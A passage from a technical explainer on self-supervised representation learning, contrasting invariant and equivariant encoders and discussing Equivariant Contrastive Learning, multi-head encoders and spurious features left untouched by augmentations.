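Equivariance is a way to avoid this loss. An invariant encoder gives the same embedding before and after an alteration $T$. An equivariant encoder lets the embedding change, but in a predictable way:

$$\text{invariant: } f(Tx)=f(x),\qquad \text{equivariant: } f(Tx)=M_T f(x)$$

Here $M_T$ is a transformation of the embedding that depends only on the alteration $T$. If $T$ shifts the hue of a photograph of a bird, $M_T$ might rotate two entries of the embedding by a matching angle. The encoder then keeps the bird's colour, and someone who knows the shift can still recognise the two views as the same bird.

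In the small model, suppose an alteration adds a known amount δ to the feature. An equivariance penalty compares the second embedding with the first plus *w*δ. The two are equal for every value of *w*, so the penalty no longer shrinks *w*, and the rest of the objective keeps it at 1.

The equation alone does not guarantee that the encoder keeps any information, because an invariant encoder satisfies it when $M_T$ is the identity, and so does a collapsed encoder. Practical methods therefore also train the encoder to retain the variation. *Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (Dangovski, Jing and colleagues, 2021) trains the network to predict which alteration, such as a rotation, an image has undergone. With this extra task, SimCLR reached 72.5% on ImageNet under linear evaluation, compared with 69.3% for the original SimCLR, though differences in training may account for part of the gap.

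Xiao and colleagues instead gave one encoder several projection heads. One head learns to ignore every alteration, and each of the others learns to ignore all but one. The shared encoder therefore has to keep colour for the head that uses it, even though another head discards it.

Equivariance protects core features that the augmentations alter, but it does nothing about spurious features that they leave alone. In the small model, a feature with *v* = 0 stays at full strength whatever the weight of the penalty. Colour was such a feature when Hamidieh and colleagues trained on coloured digits without colour distortion. Painting new backgrounds gives the background a positive *v*, while pairing two digits that share a background leaves it at zero. An invariance loss removes only variation that is present between the paired images, and it does so even if a later task needs that variation.
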